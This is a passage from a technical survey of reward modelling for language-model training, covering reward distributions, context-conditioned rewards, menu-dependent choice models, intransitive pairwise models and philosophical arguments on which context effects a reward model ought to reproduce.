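A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't show two groups with opposite opinions. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found separate clusters in the helpfulness ratings of 28% of the HelpSteer2 answers they studied. Each answer had only a handful of ratings, so some of these clusters must be due to chance. Their reward model refines random noise into a possible score, and repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have any shape. For helpfulness, these distributions were closer to people's ratings than a single distribution used for all answers. For correctness, they were closer on one measure and further away on the other two. The model also predicted several peaks for 38% of the answers on which raters nearly agreed, so a second peak is weak evidence that people's opinions are really split.

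When Wang and colleagues let the model skip the 30% of decisions where its predictions were least certain, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. When the model had to choose every time, penalising answers with a wide spread improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Most benchmarks count only one answer as correct, so predicting that people will disagree does little to raise a model's score.

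Even an accurate distribution of scores for each answer doesn't show which people like which answers. In a simulated example, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) found that distributional scores captured the uncertainty but could not separate the groups that caused it. The paper's own method, which infers a hidden variable for each user, did separate them.

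Single comparisons from anonymous people cannot separate the groups, just as they cannot reveal correlated utilities. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, although everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. Rankings of all three answers would reveal the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general theorem that hidden annotator types cannot be identified from pairwise preferences and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In this example, though, knowing which comparisons came from the same person would also be enough.

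### Writing the purpose down

Pitis and colleagues split the task into two steps. A developer or a language model first works out the purpose behind a request and puts it into words. The reward model then scores each answer by how well it serves that purpose.

Let Δ(c) be the true difference in value between two answers when the purpose is c, let Δ̂ be the reward model's estimate of that difference, and let ĉ be the guessed purpose. Then

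|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it had the right purpose. The second is how much its judgement changes because it guessed the wrong one. Suppose a technical answer is better than a plain one by 2 for a doctor. The model estimates +1.5 for a doctor and −1 for a patient, and it wrongly assumes the reader is a patient. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the doctor's preference and 2.5 from assuming the wrong reader. Pitis and colleagues prove a similar bound for cases where several purposes are possible. The developer can then choose the weight of each purpose instead of using the weights implied by the Borda count.

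The bound shows a trade-off in how detailed the description of the purpose should be. More detail makes judging easier but guessing the description harder. In the extreme case, the description could state which answer is better, and all the difficulty would be in guessing it. The bound does not show that two steps are more accurate than one, because it follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any numbers.

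To test the judging step, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two answers and two contexts, so that each context favoured a different answer. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One draft is better if the criterion is verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other is better if the criterion is the effect on the food industry. The contexts are either short criteria like these or longer scenarios about the person asking. Without the context, no model can do better than chance on average. On 100 samples of each kind, human judges agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

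| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a 13B reward model | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM, a 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B as a judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral RM after further training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Existing reward models can therefore use a written purpose, though they do better when the purpose names the criterion than when they have to infer it from a story. The further training used examples of the same kind as the test, which helps explain the near-perfect scores. On a separate set of AI-written examples, the model scored 67.9% before the training and 78.7% after it.

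Guessing the purpose was harder. The trained model correctly predicted 77.2% of 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes without any context, and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 inferred from the prompt and the two answers. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer had won, but that result is partly circular, because a context written with knowledge of the vote can reveal the vote. The gain of only 0.9 points when GPT-4 hadn't seen the vote suggests that the prompt and answers often don't show what mattered to the voter.

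A person's earlier choices are a better guide to their preferences. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles with GPT-4's help and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test set as each user would. The trained reward model agreed with these labels 53% of the time without a profile and 80% with the correct one. When GPT-4 inferred the profile from examples of the user's choices, agreement was 64% after 2 examples and 76% after 32. These simulated users had consistent tastes that fit into a short description, which may not be true of many real users.

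### Whether reward models read what they are given

Adding a purpose to the prompt helps only if the reward model uses the prompt. Dou, Chen and colleagues (*Lost in the Context*, 2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, then deleted more and more text from the start of each prompt, which included the earlier conversation.

| Share of prompt deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
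| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The model needed surprisingly little of the prompt, but this does not show that it ignored text it should have used. Dou and colleagues found that the parts most relevant to judging an answer tend to come at the end of the prompt, and the end was deleted last. A person who read only the final question might do almost as well.

Changing the prompt is a more direct test. Dou and colleagues edited some prompts so that a good answer no longer fitted, but the reward model still gave those answers high scores, and one score rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95. These are a few selected cases, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. When the model scored an answer, between 60% and 89% of the attention went to tokens that mark the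 start or end of a text, and very little went to the prompt. However, one of those markers comes right after the prompt and can carry a summary of it, so low attention to the prompt's words doesn't prove that the model ignored the prompt.

Pitis and colleagues found clearer evidence with instructions that should have reversed the usual preference. They added a note to Chatbot Arena prompts requesting bad examples and higher ratings for worse answers. A model that followed the note would agree with the original votes well under half the time. UltraRM still agreed with 72% of them and Mistral RM with 65%, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39%. Few real users would make this request, but the result shows that a reward model can keep favouring generally good answers even when the prompt plainly states a different purpose.

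Researchers have proposed two kinds of cause. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, partly blame the architecture, because a standard language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, focus on training data in which the preference depends little on the context. If the better answer in most training pairs would be better for almost any prompt, a model can reach a low loss without learning to use the prompt.

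Dou and colleagues used a language model to find the relevant parts of each prompt, then added one term to the reward model's training objective that rewards attention to those parts and another that discourages concentrating attention on a few tokens. Average accuracy on four test sets from outside the training data rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. Policies trained with the new reward model beat those trained with a standard one by 38% to 22% on helpfulness and by 62% to 29% on summaries, with the rest ties. The gain was probably larger on summaries because judging a summary requires the text it summarises.

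Pitis and colleagues changed the data instead. In their paired examples, the better answer depends on the stated purpose, so a model can't learn to predict it from the answers alone. Under the bad-examples note, Mistral RM agreed with the original votes 65% of the time before training on these pairs along with ordinary comparisons, and 52% afterwards. After this training, the note stopped the model from favouring the better answers but didn't make it favour the worse ones.

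## Models that score an answer together with its alternatives

A written purpose gives a reward model more context, but the model still scores each answer on its own. A developer could also show the model the other answers on the menu. Its scores could then reproduce the attraction and compromise effects and fit preferences involving near-copies or cycles, which a single fixed score per answer cannot. But training a policy requires one ranking of its possible answers, and a menu-dependent score can rank the same two answers differently on different menus.

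### Writing the menu into the score

Let u_j(S) be the score of option j when the menu is S. The choice probabilities are

P(j; S) = e^(u_j(S)) / Σ e^(u_k(S)),

where the sum runs over every option k in S. This is Luce's formula, except that the scores may change with the menu. Without further limits it fits any choices at all, so researchers give the score more structure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, start from a form that Batsell and Polking proposed in 1985:

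u_j(S) = v_j + Σ v_j(k) + Σ v_j(k, l) + …

Here v_j is a base value. The first sum has a term for each other option k on the menu, the second has a term for each pair of other options, and the series continues up to a term for all the other options together.

A positive v_j(k) produces the attraction effect when k is the decoy and j is the target. Suppose the target and the competitor both score 0, and the decoy adds 0.5 to the target's score. The odds of choosing the target over the competitor rise from 1 to 1.65. If 2% of people choose the decoy, the target's share rises from 50% to 61%, which is impossible in a random utility model. A negative v_j(k) produces the similarity effect. If the car and the two buses all have base values of 0, and each bus lowers the other's score by ln 2, the car keeps half the choices and each bus gets a quarter.

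To represent the compromise effect, a model needs a term for pairs of alternatives, because an option is in the middle only when there is another on each side. If j is the middle option and k and l are the two extremes, a positive v_j(k, l) raises j's score only when both k and l are present.

On a menu of five, each option has a base value and 15 terms for the other four options, with four for single options, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four together. That makes 16 terms per option and 80 in total. Even perfect data could not determine all 80, because the 26 possible menus of two or more options give only 49 independent choice shares. The number of terms also grows exponentially with the number of options, and a menu of twenty has more than ten million.

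Most models therefore cut the series short. Stopping after the terms for single options leaves 25 terms for five options and 400 for twenty, but the model then gets some effects wrong. With three identical buses, the terms above would lower each bus's score by 2 ln 2, and the car's share would rise to 57% when it should stay at 50%. A small positive term for each pair of buses would correct this. In real data, stopping early can worsen the fit only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues fitted records of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled to the shops, a model that stopped at pairs had an average log loss of 1.534, compared with 1.533 for the full series.

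### Networks that learn the terms

A table of terms can work for a fixed range of products, and a 2019 model by Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander learns such a table for single options. But an AI's answers are new each time, so a network would have to compute the terms from the text. Pfannschmidt and colleagues proposed two designs that compute scores from a description of each option. One estimates how much each of the others raises or lowers an option's score, then averages these effects and adds a base value. The other, called FATE, averages the descriptions of all the options into a summary of the menu, then scores each option with that summary as an extra input. FATE needs less computation on long menus because it computes the summary only once.

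One of their tests was to pick out the points in a set that no other point dominates, which requires comparing the points with each other. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the two networks scored 0.94 and 0.91, and a context-free network scored 0.61. The advantage was much smaller on real data. The better of the two networks scored 0.20 on hotel searches, against 0.16 for the best context-free model, and the gaps on two sets of document searches were about 0.02. The researchers concluded that these datasets contain only limited context-dependence.

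DeepHalo builds the series one layer at a time. Each layer averages information about the whole menu, combines the average with each option's description, and adds the result to the network's current representation of that option. In the basic version, one layer captures the effects of single options and two layers capture the effects of pairs, so the developer decides where the series stops by choosing the number of layers. The table gives the average log loss on new choices, where lower is better.

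| Choices | Luce's formula with simple scores | RUMnet, a context-free network | FATE | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel in London | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.643 |
| Hotels on Expedia | 2.624 | 2.578 | 2.552 | 2.526 |

Much of the improvement over Luce's formula comes from scoring each option more flexibly, not from accounting for the menu. In the London data, RUMnet achieved over four fifths of the improvement this way. Some of the remaining gain may only reflect who saw which menu, since people who search for different things see different hotels. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* identified this problem.

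Neither Pfannschmidt and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their networks on judgements of AI answers. Each hotel in the Expedia data has 35 listed features, such as price and star rating. Choosing between these hotels is therefore closer to the numerical choices where the attraction effect is strongest than to choosing between written answers.

### Comparing two answers without scoring either

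Even with a menu of two, the series allows more than a Bradley–Terry model does. The log-odds of A over B are

v_A + v_A(B) − v_B − v_B(A),

which can take any value for any pair, so the product rule no longer holds. The nested-logit correction of Bakshi and colleagues is a restricted version of this, with one multiplier for each kind of relationship. As with correlated utilities, learning how a third answer changes these odds takes choices from larger menus.

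The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers per answer, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the log-odds of A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign, so the prediction does not depend on which answer comes first. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The formula can also represent a cycle. If the numbers for three answers are drawn as arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise log-odds. The network processes each answer once, whereas a model that processes both answers together must run for every pair.

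Besides succeeding on artificial cycles, this model was more accurate than a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, an ordinary benchmark for picking the better of two answers to a prompt. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get every such pair right, so the gain is not evidence of cycles in people's preferences. A network may simply be easier to train when it can use several numbers per answer.

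Cycles and similar inconsistencies may matter more when the labels come from AI judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that the pairwise choices of every language model tested violated a strong form of transitivity. No single ordering with independent random errors could explain the violations.

### An option to reject everything

Two other methods keep one score per answer and change what the score measures or which labels it learns from. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every answer on the menu. If R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and rejecting everything always scores 0, then

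P(y chosen) = e^(R(x, y)) / (1 + Σ e^(R(x, y′))),

where the sum runs over the answers on the menu. The score is now the log-odds of choosing an answer over rejecting them all. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it means something by itself, because a positive score shows that people would more often accept the answer than reject everything. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a similar label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but its creators removed those pairs before training.

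Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. When a small language model wrote one continuation for each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model accepted 104 bad ones. When the reward model picked the best of 32 continuations for each prompt, it accepted 210 bad ones, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad continuation that scores too high by chance. Rho and Lee then had the language model write up to two batches of 16, and accepted the best continuation only if its score passed a threshold that rose with the number of continuations. The number of bad continuations accepted fell to 63, and the average quality of the selected continuations fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

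The score still assumes Luce's axiom, as Rho and Lee acknowledge, and their simulated annotators followed Luce's formula exactly. With real annotators, near-copies would distort the score. Suppose half of annotators find an answer acceptable and half would reject it. If it is the only answer on the menu, it scores 0. If the menu also contains a near-copy, each version gets a quarter of the choices and scores −0.69, which marks both as unacceptable although nobody's opinion has changed.

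### Giving some labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to reduce the influence of context that has led annotators astray. Their method gives each label i a trust parameter βᵢ between 0 and 1, so that the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = σ(βᵢ (r(A) − r(B))).

An AI judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a known bias, and the method sets the trust in each label to βᵢ = σ(k(θ − D)). Here θ is the value of D at which trust is one half, and k controls how sharply trust falls as D rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.1 gets a trust of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. When two answers have equal scores, one label with the higher trust affects them about 18 times as strongly as three opposing labels with the lower trust combined.

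Horter and colleagues used questions with known right answers, drawn from research on errors such as anchoring, and set three out of four labels to favour the biased answer. The model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training on these labels, 1.8% after training with equal trust in every label, and 67.6% after training with variable trust. The judge needed only 20 checked examples of each bias, but the improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. It was over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and at most one point for the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%.

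The judge supplied much of the correct information, since it identified the biased answer 82% of the time while only a quarter of the labels were right. This method works when a judge can tell which answer is mistaken, but when someone asks for advice, there may be two good answers and no mistake to find. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. The method cannot predict the biased choices themselves, so it loses some accuracy on the prediction test but may do better on the value test.

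### A test of a model that reads the whole menu

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then made 299,463 calls to the model. In most of the tests, Jev had to match a customer's request to the right label, such as a type of banking query. For each text, the researchers offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third.

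Every kind of added label changed the odds between the two original labels. After the researchers allowed for random variation between calls, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.52 in log-odds on texts where both original labels were plausible. A shift of 0.3 would turn a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%. Even a label from an unrelated topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, caused a shift of about 0.2. But Jev's top choice changed for only 5–6% of the banking texts, except when the new label was a paraphrase.

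Some of the shifts resembled human menu effects. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer mainly lowered that answer's probability, as the similarity effect predicts. There was no sign of an attraction effect. When the new label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's probability fell from 66% to 64%, whereas Luce's formula predicts a fall to 49%.

The researchers then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This nearly removed the shift, which fell below 0.02, but the option with the highest probability of a yes was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. For 128 options, accuracy was 69% with separate questions and 85% with a single list.

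The result suggests that a reward model that reads all the options together may respond to ones that ought to be irrelevant, including in ways that people do not. The 8.7-point loss is harder to apply to reward models. Labels in a list help define one another, since a query about a "declined card" is easier to classify when "card not working" is also an option, whereas a written answer is complete on its own. Part of the loss may also come from the yes-or-no format. Kev-4B, a model that always scores options separately, was right slightly more often than Jev on the hard texts when there were only two options (75% against 73%), but fell behind when there were 255. Finally, each text had one correct label, but there may be no correct choice between two answers. Rajput and colleagues leave preference tasks and a comparison with people to later work.

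### Which menu to train on

A menu-dependent score suits a product that shows several drafts at once, because the developer knows the menu. But a chatbot usually gives its user one answer, and choice data cannot determine an answer's score when it is the only option, because a person with one option always "chooses" it. If a model added 1 to an answer's score only when that answer was alone, every predicted choice would stay the same. The base value v_j is therefore not the value of an answer to someone who sees nothing else.

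Any ranking of answers thus depends on the menu of alternatives, which the developer has to assume. Suppose a user asks for help with a slow laptop. Answer A is a short checklist with a base value of 1.0, and answer B is a detailed guide with a base value of 0.8. Answers C and D are copies of B and A, respectively, each with a mistake added. C and D always score 0, but each adds 0.5 to the score of the answer it copies when both are present.

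| Assumed menu | Score of A | Score of B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| A, B and C | 1.0 | 1.3 | B |
| A, B and D | 1.5 | 0.8 | A |
| A, B, C and D | 1.5 | 1.3 | A |

A policy trained on the second menu would learn to write detailed guides, and one trained on any of the others would learn to write checklists, even though the user is the same in every case and sees neither C nor D.

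One response is to fix the reference menu. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge compare every new answer with the same small set of anchor answers. The reward then ranks answers consistently, but the ranking depends on the choice of anchors. In the example, A beats C 73% of the time and B beats C 79% of the time, so B ranks first if C is the only anchor. If D is the only anchor, A ranks first, because A beats D 82% of the time and B beats D 69% of the time. Using both anchors reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, since B still ranks first if C makes up more than 70% of the anchors. A developer can at least inspect a fixed set of anchors and avoid near-copies of particular answers.

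Another reply is to replace the menu with a rival policy, as in the two-player game behind maximal lotteries. The reward then depends on how often people would prefer the policy's answer to the rival's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the aim as finding a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training against the starting policy, the current policy, and a running average of the policy's past versions. A fixed rival has the same weakness as a set of anchors, so a rival that improves is better because it stops writing answers like C and D. In the laptop example, A beats each of the other three answers, so a policy that always writes A cannot lose, and flawed copies no longer affect the result.

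An answer that wins a side-by-side comparison may not satisfy someone who sees only that answer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports results for policies trained with its pairwise model and with a Bradley–Terry model, using an AI judge to compare their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The policies trained with the pairwise model had the higher win rate in all twelve matched comparisons, but in only two after a correction for answer length. Their answers were up to 65% longer. A judge may reward extra detail when there is a shorter answer for contrast, but a reader who sees only the longer answer might just find it long.

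Developers can also average over many sets of alternatives. In Wang and colleagues' other method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, the judge compares them with one another, and each answer's reward is its number of wins. If the judge's verdicts form a cycle, the method drops those with the least support until a consistent ranking remains. The policy trained this way scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 35.8% when the rewards were the judge's stated probabilities. The training of *Nemotron 3 Nano* needed fewer comparisons, only two per answer, and used the average result as the reward. Its developers found that answers quickly grew longer, so they added a bonus for brevity.

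Counting wins in this way gives the Borda count, with the policy's own answers as the rivals. Each group gets a single ranking, but a flawed copy can still change which answer comes first, and the rewards shift as the policy's answers change. If the policy often produces C early in training, it will learn to favour B, and that preference may reverse once C becomes rare. Comparing every pair also takes much more computation as groups grow. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) return to a judge that scores each answer separately. They train it on groups of chosen and rejected answers so that its scores are comparable across sets of candidates. This restores a fixed ranking by again assuming that the alternatives do not matter.

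None of these replies uses evidence from people who saw only one answer. Rho and Lee's reject option suggests collecting it by showing annotators a single answer and asking whether they would accept it. Near-copies could not split the vote, and the annotator would be in much the same position as the user. But such labels give little information about small differences in quality. If people accept one answer 95% of the time and another 97% of the time, a developer would need about 1,500 judgements of each to detect the difference reliably. If 60% of people preferred the second answer when they saw both, about 200 comparisons would be enough.

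## Which context effects a reward model ought to copy

A reward model that receives the menu, the wording or the purpose can learn to copy their effects on people's choices. Whether it should depends on why the choices change. A reader's profession can be a good reason to prefer one answer, unlike the order of the answers on the screen. Economists and philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about how to tell such cases apart, and their main finding is that people's choices alone are not enough to do it.

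### Inconsistent choices with good reasons

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. The guest would like the apple but politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one.

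Adding a second apple raises the probability that the guest takes the first from zero to one. The guest has made no mistake, but this change violates regularity, as the attraction effect does, so no random utility model can explain it.

In another of Sen's examples, someone would rather have tea at a distant acquaintance's house than stay at home, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the offer, which Sen calls the epistemic value of the menu. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain both choices by a fixed ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: tea in a house without drugs, staying at home, tea in a house where people use cocaine, and taking cocaine. Suppose the first three are worth 1, 0 and −2, and the guest at first sees a 10% chance that the host uses cocaine.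 Accepting tea is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 on average, which is better than staying at home. The offer changes the guest's beliefs about the host but not the guest's values, and accepting tea is now worth −2.

Good manners can even make pairwise choices circular. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a version in which the guest picks one of two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one, so no single score per dessert fits all three choices.

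Annotators can also learn from a menu. Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks what to take for a headache. Answer A clearly recommends ibuprofen, and answer C vaguely suggests asking a pharmacist. An annotator who knows little about medicine may prefer A. If the menu also includes answer B, which warns that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding with blood thinners, the same annotator will rank C above A. A reward model should copy the second ranking even for users who never see B, because the danger doesn't depend on which answers are shown. An ordinary context-free score can represent this ranking, as long as the labels come from people who know about the danger.

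The apple case is different because the reason for leaving the apple depends on what remains for the other guests. A reward model can represent that reason only if its input includes the menu or some description of it.

### Describing the options more finely

One reply to Sen is that his examples describe the options too coarsely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple when another is left. If the guest values taking an apple when another is left at 1, taking nothing at 0 and taking the last apple at −1, a single score for each act explains both choices. On this view, a developer can keep a context-free score and add the missing detail to the text that the model scores.

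Bossert and Suzumura keep the coarse descriptions and state the norm separately, as a list of options that a person may not take from particular menus. The person then picks the best permitted option. In the apple example, the norm forbids only taking the apple from the one-apple basket, so a guest who prefers an apple to nothing makes both choices Sen describes. A developer could similarly apply a fixed rule first and use the scores only to rank the answers that pass.

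Describing options more finely can make any choices look consistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different options, this cycle becomes a ranking with the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Any cycle can be removed this way, so requiring preferences to be consistent no longer rules anything out. Unrestricted norms have the same problem, because a norm could forbid everything on each menu except what the person chose.

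The philosopher John Broome, who raised this problem in 1991, proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. If cowardice really makes staying at home worse, Maurice can treat staying at home when he could go mountaineering as a different outcome from staying at home when he could visit Rome. Under the same rule, Herb can't treat Fiat as two outcomes, because the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares are on offer.

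Filipović notes that Broome also rejects splitting an outcome when a comparison only brings new considerations to mind without changing how good the outcome is. That would exclude the attraction effect, since a decoy may give people an easy argument for choosing the target but does not make the target better.

Broome's rule requires a view about which differences matter, and Filipović argues that this makes it circular in hard cases. Suppose that if Maurice turned down a trip to the mountains, he would spend the evening at home watching a documentary about them and feel silly. To know whether feeling silly counts as a relevant difference, we must know whether it makes the evening worse, which is close to asking whether Maurice may rationally care about it. Mamou instead allows every detail that the chooser finds relevant and leaves the question of which descriptions are acceptable to a separate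 theory. Filipović replies that without such a theory, Herb's preferences would be allowed, and suggests accepting that preferences need not be transitive in every domain.

This circularity matters less to a developer than to a philosopher looking for a general account of rationality. A developer only needs defensible judgments about a fairly short list of contexts, and can publish them for others to dispute.

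### What the rule implies for the model's input

Under Broome's rule, a reward model's input should include a context only if that context could justify preferring one answer to another.

| Context | Does it justify a preference? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is a doctor | Yes | Put this in the prompt |
| Another answer revealed a real danger | Yes, whether or not the user sees that answer | Collect labels from informed annotators |
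| The user will see several drafts at once | Yes, if a near-copy adds nothing useful | Score the drafts as a set |
| The answer came first on the screen | No | Randomise the order and leave it out |
| The answer counts lives saved instead of deaths | No, if the facts are the same | Train the model to give both versions equal scores |
| A flawed copy of the answer was on the menu | No | Keep such copies out of the comparisons |

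Broome also states the rule in a second form, which allows any two outcomes to count as different but requires people to be indifferent between them if nothing justifies a preference. Broome regards the two forms as equivalent, but developers have to implement them differently in a reward model. A developer can withhold the screen order from the model because it never appears in the text. But "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are different text, and the model receives whichever one the answer contains. Here the developer has to use the second form, for example by adding a penalty to the training loss when the two versions get different scores.

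Withholding a context from a reward model does not remove its influence on the labels. In the earlier example, where most annotators preferred A under one wording and B under the other, a model that didn't receive the wording learned a blend of the two preferences. If every label had come from the first wording, the score would have included that wording's full effect. Leaving out the screen order works only because randomisation puts each answer first half the time.

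### Counting only preferences that hold in every frame

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard for economic policy that uses only people's choices, which may appeal to a developer who wants to avoid judging reasons. Roughly, option X ranks above Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the circumstances. If the person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the two stay unranked.

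Suppose an annotator judges three answers to a question about sleeping better. Answer A is short and plain. Answer B is detailed, with some excellent advice and some tedious passages, and answer C is a copy of B with a serious mistake added. The annotator sees each pair twice, with a different question each time, and the two questions ought to give the same result.

| Pair | "Which would you keep?" | "Which would you throw away?" |
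|---|---|---|
| A and B | Keeps B | Throws away B, so A remains |
| A and C | Keeps A | Throws away C, so A remains |
| B and C | Keeps B | Throws away C, so B remains |

A and B both rank above C, because C never survives against either. Neither A nor B ranks above the other, because each survives once when the two are compared. Perhaps the first question draws attention to B's strengths and the second to its weaknesses.

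Giving A and B the same score would misrepresent this. Suppose A′ is a slightly improved version of A. The annotator prefers A′ to A under both questions, but still switches between A′ and B depending on the question. If unranked answers got equal scores, A and A′ would both score the same as B, and therefore the same as each other, but A′ has to score higher than A. Any single score gives B a fixed position relative to A and A′, which the annotator's choices don't support.

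Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions their ranking contains no cycles, and that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling what people choose. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends this ranking as a way to respect people's choices without making assumptions about their underlying aims, which may be impossible to verify.

The criterion's drawback is that it treats choices made for good reasons the same as mistakes. It cannot rank taking the apple against taking nothing, since the guest chooses each when the other is available. It also cannot rank tea against staying at home, though it ranks both above cocaine. Studying people in more circumstances can remove rankings from a given set of options but never add any, so one badly worded question can remove a ranking that every other question supports. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion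 often fails to rank options and say that it can be refined. A developer could, for instance, throw out answers to a question that annotators had misread, but would need evidence beyond the choices to know that they had misread it.

The criterion is also too strict for labels from many people, because a single dissenting label would leave two answers unranked. A developer could relax it by requiring only that the majority favour the same answer under every wording. An answer with 80% support under one wording and 60% under the other would then rank first, but the two answers would stay unranked if support fell to 40% under the second wording.

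### Why choices cannot separate values from errors

The opposite strategy is to infer people's real values and their errors together, then keep only the values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this cannot be done from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions with whatever biases the person has. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

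For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not choose between these explanations:

| What the person values | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| What most of us would suppose | With familiar human biases |
| The exact opposite | By choosing what a person with the opposite values would avoid |
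| Doing whatever they in fact do | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out an explanation, and show that preferring simple explanations does not help here. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward produces the behaviour in one short step, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are barely longer than that description, so they are among the simplest. The second row is the first with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, so those two are about equally simple.

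The proof assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the simplest ones. It has to include many details about human error, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The same ambiguity affects the labels in the two-wording example, where the log-odds of preferring A were +1.39 and −0.41. A may be better by 1.39, and the second wording misled people. B may be better by 0.41, and the first wording misled them. Or A may be better by 0.49, with the first wording shifting people 0.90 toward A and the second shifting them 0.90 toward B. All three explanations fit the data exactly, and collecting more labels would not show which is right.

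Every reward model depends on assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as acting reasonably on those values, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. This rules out the possibility that people value the opposite of what they choose, but it doesn't settle which wording to trust when different wordings of a question lead to different choices.

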